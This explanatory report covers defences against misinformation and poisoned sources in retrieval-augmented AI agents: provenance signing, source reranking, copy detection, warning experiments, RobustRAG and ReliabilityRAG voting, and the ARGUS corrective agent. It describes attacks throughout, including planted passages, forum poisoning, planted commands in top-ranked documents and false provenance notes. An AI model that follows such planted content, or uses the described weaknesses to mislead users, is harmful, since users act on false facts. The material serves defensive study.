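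Keeping the original data is less useful against misinformation. It preserves rare facts that people had already written down, but it doesn't remove a falsehood that thousands of new pages repeat. An archive from before chatbots also can't correct a claim about a later event. If supplier A's certificate lapsed last year, every page that mentions the lapse is new, and a developer has to tell those pages apart from new ones that copied A's website.

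## Defences and what they cost

People can try to stop a false claim at its source, when an agent retrieves it, evaluates it or passes it on, or after it has done harm. Removing a claim at the source protects every agent that would have read it. A check inside one agent protects only that agent's user, but the developer can add it without anyone else's cooperation.

### At the source

A publisher can sign a document with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the document came from the key's owner and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA, a standard backed by camera makers, software companies and news organisations, gives images, video and other files a signed record of their origin and edits. Checking a signature takes very little computation, but publishers have to guard their keys, and many websites strip the record when somebody uploads a file.

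A signature proves who published a page, but not that the page is true. If supplier A signs the web page that shows its old certificate, the bakery's agent learns only that A published the page. It would help more if the certifier signed its certificates and published a signed list of the ones that had lapsed. The agent could then check that list instead of relying on copies of a certificate. But most forum users sign nothing, so an agent that read only signed pages would lose almost all first-hand advice.

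Models also need to use provenance records sensibly. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims, each with three reprints and a table tracing all three to the same wire story. The table cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the claims from 76% to 1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 100% to 49%, but had no effect on phi4. A false note that the reprints were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance. But a note describing three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%, although the model couldn't check the note. Someone who can attach unsigned notes may therefore find it easier to discredit a true story than to promote a false one.

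Moderators and wiki editors can remove a false claim before most agents see it. Their work costs AI companies nothing, but it takes volunteers' time and sometimes silences honest users, as when the supplement forum banned all new posts about peptides. Moderation works well on obvious vandalism, but not on a planted recommendation that looks like a real one.

### Weighting sources at retrieval

A retrieval system can rank pages by the reliability of their source as well as by how closely they match the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the two:

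$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s)$$

where $\text{sim}(q,d)$ is the similarity between question $q$ and document $d$, and $\lambda(s)$ is a weight for the type of source. Suppose a forum post has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and a regulator's notice has a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9. The notice then wins by 0.63 to 0.45, although the post matches the question better. In a test on 120 health documents, weighting raised the share of good results among the top five from 48% to 72%.

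This defence takes only one multiplication per document, but it needs labels that identify the weak sources, which were provided in the test. It also fails when an attacker can write on a trusted site. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes AuthRank, a 2025 defence that scores a source's authority much as Google's PageRank does. AuthRank relies on authoritative sites being hard to pollute, and two attacks break this assumption, including the forum attack by Zhang and colleagues. Dropping user-generated pages would stop the forum attack but would also lose the experience that honest users share.

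One fixed weight per site is also too crude, because a source can be reliable on one question and not on another. Supplier A's website is probably the best source for A's phone number and a poor one for whether A makes the best bread bags. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores each page separately for each question, and looks for sources with a material interest in the answer. The score only sets the order for reviewing the pages. It isn't the probability that a page is false, since a company with something to sell may still be telling the truth.

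### Counting sources instead of pages

Metales and colleagues tested ways to stop copied reports from counting as corroboration. They simulated a stream of news reports in which an attacker publishes each lie once and adds ten copies, while most true claims appear in only one or two places. A rule that accepted any claim reported three times let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims.

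A stricter rule required two reports that software had not linked as copies. It still let in 57% of the lies. The software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

and one missed copy was enough to look like a second source. Under this rule an attacker gains by sending more copies.

Removing the copies the software had found and letting a language model judge what remained worked better. The share of copied lies that the four tested models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

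Rewording defeats software that compares phrases, so the team also compared names, dates and figures. A rewrite usually keeps them, while a second reporter usually adds some. The novelty of a later report $r$ compared with an earlier report $o$ is

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{\text{items in } r \text{ that are missing from } o}{\text{all items in } r}$$

A report has a novelty of 0.2 if eight of its ten names and figures were in the earlier report. The team treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports.

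They then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both kinds of detector. Without the detectors, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims, depending on the attack. With them, it accepted 9% of false claims spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 showed similar gains, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

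An attacker can still get past this defence by inventing one or two witnesses, or by having several sites tell the same lie without copying one another. The novelty test also recognised only 17% of the pairs of news articles that reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists add names and figures of their own.

Another option is to ask a model where the information first came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test that groups an answer's sources by "evidence root" and passes the answer only if it has at least two roots. A page that merely says several outlets have reported something doesn't add a root. This test could catch journalists' reworkings that the novelty test misses, but only if the pages show where their information came from, which AI rewrites often don't.

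### The objection to trusted-source lists

Any list of trusted sources depends on somebody's judgement, which may be biased. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women, and thinks this bias has probably entered the data sets behind automated fact-checking. An agent that relied on such ratings could systematically exclude marginalised people without the user seeing what was missing.

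Requiring more than one source also puts new information at a disadvantage, because the first report of an event often comes from a single source. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule requiring two apparently separate sources let through 80% of the true claims when 20% of them had only one source. When 80% of them had only one source, the rule let through 22% of the true claims but 43% to 46% of the copied lies.

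However, even without a list, models favour particular sites and outlets, as the shopping and news experiments described earlier found. Nobody can read those preferences or ask for a correction, whereas critics can at least inspect a published list and argue with it.

The objection is therefore strongest against lists that exclude every unlisted source. A softer method can lose far fewer true claims. When phi4 judged the evidence after the software had removed copies, it could still accept a claim with one source, and the loss of true claims stayed between 1.0 and 2.6 points regardless of how many had only one source.

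The right choice also depends on the question. The certifier decides whether supplier A's certificate is valid, so an agent that relies only on the certifier's register isn't ignoring a better source. But patients may notice a drug's unpleasant side effect long before a health authority does. An agent could show the user the patients' posts, labelled as unconfirmed, and still require stronger evidence before acting on them. That would keep new and minority information visible while limiting the damage from a lie.

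### Giving the agent a warning

Schlichtkrull's October 2025 experiment tested whether agents reject a misleading document when they have good reason to. Each of 19 models played a research agent whose search had returned one document, and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. There were 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted them and Schlichtkrull edited them by hand.

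Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the document (the fact-check), a critical account of its publisher (the source warning), or both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that the models passed on.

| What the agent received | Lowest of 19 models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| With a fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
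| With a source warning | 0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| With both | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

With both warnings, eight models passed on none of the documents, and only Cohere's Command R+ passed on more than 10%. The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models, though this may reflect how Schlichtkrull worded the two warnings. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The smallest Llama model made the best use of a fact-check, passing on 3.3% of the documents, compared with 20% for the largest Llama model.

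Without a warning, whether a model rejected a document depended heavily on its subject. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents and accepted all ten about charities. Of the 19 models, only DeepSeek R1 rejected a charity document, and it rejected just one. Schlichtkrull suggests that real agents may be especially vulnerable to fake disaster appeals because people want to donate quickly, before reliable evidence has appeared online.

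The experiment supplied the warnings, and they were always correct. A real agent would have to find them, which is the harder part. Suppose an average model gets both warnings 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. It would pass on

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 88\% \approx 38\%$$

of the misleading documents instead of 5%. Also, every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The results don't show how often a mistaken warning would make an agent throw out something true.

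*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a defence works when it is given correct credibility scores and when a model has to estimate them. The system breaks documents into short factual statements, scores each for credibility, and builds its answer from statements that are both credible and relevant. The researchers tested it on questions that require facts from several documents, adding one misleading document per question. On one set of 1,000 questions, Llama 3 8B answered 49.9% correctly without the misleading documents and 19.3% with them. The system raised this to 53.4% with correct credibility scores, but only to 40.3% with estimated ones. That was barely better than the 38.6% achieved by discarding documents with low estimated scores.

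The scoring model rates how plausible a statement is, based on its training data. This could expose a false claim about Albert Einstein, but "supplier A holds a valid certificate" would seem plausible even if it were false.

### A five-step check

To find its own warnings, an agent has to do something like a fact-checker's job. Schlichtkrull proposes five steps, shown here for the bakery:

1. Choose which claims to check. The certificate matters because an order depends on it, while the colour of the bags can wait.
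2. Search for evidence outside the document. The agent looks for the certifier's register and for earlier fact-checks, which are often useful because false claims tend to recur.
3. Examine the sources. The agent asks who runs each site, what they stand to gain and whether they have been reliable before.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim. The agent also needs a rule for cases where it finds no evidence or the evidence conflicts, such as asking the baker before it orders.
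5. Explain the decision. The agent tells the baker that A's website and the register disagree, and why it trusted the register.

Each check requires more searches and model calls, which add cost and delay. The first step limits this by applying the full procedure only to claims that matter, but an attacker can exploit it with a lie that looks too minor to check.

The other steps can fail too. Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated systems judged 60–65% of real-world claims correctly, and that an attacker can plant false evidence in the places they search. In a data void, the second step may find only copies of the original claim. Schlichtkrull therefore advises caution about giving agents risky powers, such as making payments, even if they check facts.

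### Outvoting a few bad passages

An agent can also limit the influence of any one passage without working out which passage is false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. Separating the passages prevents one from discrediting the others.

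The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose the bakery's agent looks up supplier A's certificate and retrieves ten passages, two of which an attacker has planted. Of the other eight, six list the certificate as lapsed, one outdated passage lists it as valid, and one doesn't mention it.

| | Lapsed | Valid | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight honest passages | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two planted passages | 0 | 2 | 0 |
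| Total | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The agent correctly concludes that the certificate has lapsed. Whatever the attacker writes, two passages can add at most two votes. The result is therefore certain if the winner's lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones:

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the honest votes for the first and second answers, and $k'$ is the number of planted passages. In this case the lead is $6 - 1 = 5$, which is more than 2. If the honest passages had split 4 to 3, the lead would have been only 1, and the two planted passages could have changed the result to 4 to 5.

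The guarantee depends on most of the relevant passages being right. Suppose instead that eight of the ten passages come from trade directories that copied A's old certificate, and only the register and a trade newspaper report that it has lapsed. Nobody has attacked the agent, but "valid" wins by 8 to 2. Even if two directories corrected their pages, "valid" would still win by 6 to 4. Answering from each passage separately makes this worse in one respect, because the model never processes the passages together and so can't detect that eight of them share a source. If the agent counted the eight copies as one passage, the vote would be 2 to 1 for "lapsed".

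Most questions don't have a fixed set of answers to vote on, so RobustRAG also has a version that counts keywords. It collects the keywords from each separate answer, drops the rare ones, and asks the model to answer from what is left. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about recent news with Mistral 7B, a small model. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the same model with no defence. For 38% of the questions, they could guarantee a correct answer even if one passage in ten was bad, whatever it contained. Actual attacks did less damage than that worst case, with a planted falsehood succeeding 15% of the time, compared with 80% without the defence. With five bad passages in ten, they couldn't guarantee a correct answer to any of the questions.

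RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. It also wrote worse long answers, because a list of keywords leaves out most of what the passages contain. On biographies, Mistral's average grade fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. A more serious limit for agents is that many tasks require facts from several documents. For example, if one record shows who holds a certificate and another shows who delivered on time, a question about both can't be answered from either record alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but leave this to future work.

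*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduced the loss of detail by voting on documents instead of keywords. The system also answers from each document separately, but then uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favour of documents the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads those documents in full.

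With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, this defence scored 80.1 on biographies, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81.0 for no defence. It also resisted attacks slightly better than RobustRAG. In Shen and colleagues' main test, when a command was planted in the top-ranked document, accuracy on news questions was 70% with this defence, 68% with RobustRAG and 49% with no defence. They report similar trends for planted falsehoods.

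Their mathematical guarantee holds only if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, and the method assumes that high-ranking pages are harder to corrupt. Marketers and propagandists work to make that assumption false. Copies are a problem here too, because the eight directories would form the largest set without contradictions. The system would then discard the certifier's register for disagreeing with them, even though the register is correct. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a related weakness in agents that cross-check by themselves. In a 2026 evaluation, ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several poisoned pages supported one another.

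### Correcting messages between agents

In a team of agents, a developer can check the messages between agents as well as the sources. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, built ARGUS, which adds a corrective agent to the team. Checking every message would take a lot of computation, so ARGUS monitors only some of the channels between agents, starting with those that lie on the most short routes through the team. After each round, it estimates what the misinformation is meant to achieve and moves to the busy channels whose messages best fit that estimate.

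The corrective agent reads each message on those channels and compares each sentence with its model's built-in knowledge. If it finds a conflict, it rewrites the message to include a correction and an explanation meant to persuade the next agent.

Li and colleagues tested ARGUS on 108 tasks with teams of agents running on four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They planted false arguments in one agent's instructions, in its tools or in a shared database. A grading model scored how closely the team's final answer served the false goal, from 0 to 10. Planting the arguments raised the average score from 1.28 to 4.71, and ARGUS brought it down to about 3.4. ARGUS also raised the task success rate from about 71% to 78%, compared with 87% without an attack. It was least effective against the poisoned database.

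These gains are moderate and come from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts what the model has learned, so the corrective agent usually had the right answer available. They acknowledge that ARGUS adds computation and is poorly suited to facts that come from outside sources and change over time, which would include a recently lapsed certificate. Missing knowledge wasn't the only limit, since giving the corrective agent the true facts improved the scores by only another 0.2 or so. The false claims had probably already influenced work that a later correction didn't undo.

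Another approach is to give each agent a trust score. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the score rises when an agent is right and falls when it is wrong, and agents are told to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority. This could protect a team in which most members have read the same false page. But somebody has to know the right answers to keep the scores, and an agent could earn trust on easy questions before misleading the team on an important one. In the experiments on conflicting sources, some models also ignored a source's track record even when they could read it. Sceptical prompts and verifier agents have similar limits, and work best when agents can access the original record.

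### Tracing and removing a false claim

Once somebody discovers a false claim, they have to find everything that depends on it. Suppose the bakery's agent saved the note "supplier A is certified" in March, used it in a supplier comparison in May, and added A to a list of approved suppliers in June. Deleting the note would leave the comparison and the list in place. A search for the word "certified" would miss the list, which contains only A's name.

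To clean up properly, the agent would need a record of where each entry came from and which later entries drew on it. The baker could then find the note that came from A's website, follow the links to the comparison and the list, and have the agent check each again. Deleting every linked entry would be simpler but would also remove correct information, such as the other firms' prices. Neither method would retract a comparison that the bakery had already posted online.

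*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on advice from 23 experts, recommends that reports on agent security incidents include what the agent read from and wrote to its memory. It also recommends recording which tasks the agent delegated, so that investigators can find where the problem started. These records take up storage and may contain private data, and attackers may target the reporting system itself.

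Investigators also need the records to last long enough. The EU AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but doesn't specifically require these to include memory entries or delegated tasks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. If the agent saved the false note in early March and ordered the bags in late September, the March log might already have been deleted.

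### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which it defines as attacks that manipulate training data. It also covers attacks that tamper with pre-trained components or use inputs designed to make a model err. A document planted in a retrieval store could count as such an input, even though it falls outside the definition of data poisoning. Because the provision concerns attacks, it would not cover an outdated web page written in good faith.

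The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The logging rules have the same new dates. But according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies may therefore have to report an incident before the law requires them to keep the logs that would explain it.

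Most of the agents in this account would not be high-risk under the Act. An agent that screens job applicants would have to meet the requirements, but one that orders bread bags would not, even if thousands of bakeries used it and all relied on the same false certificate.
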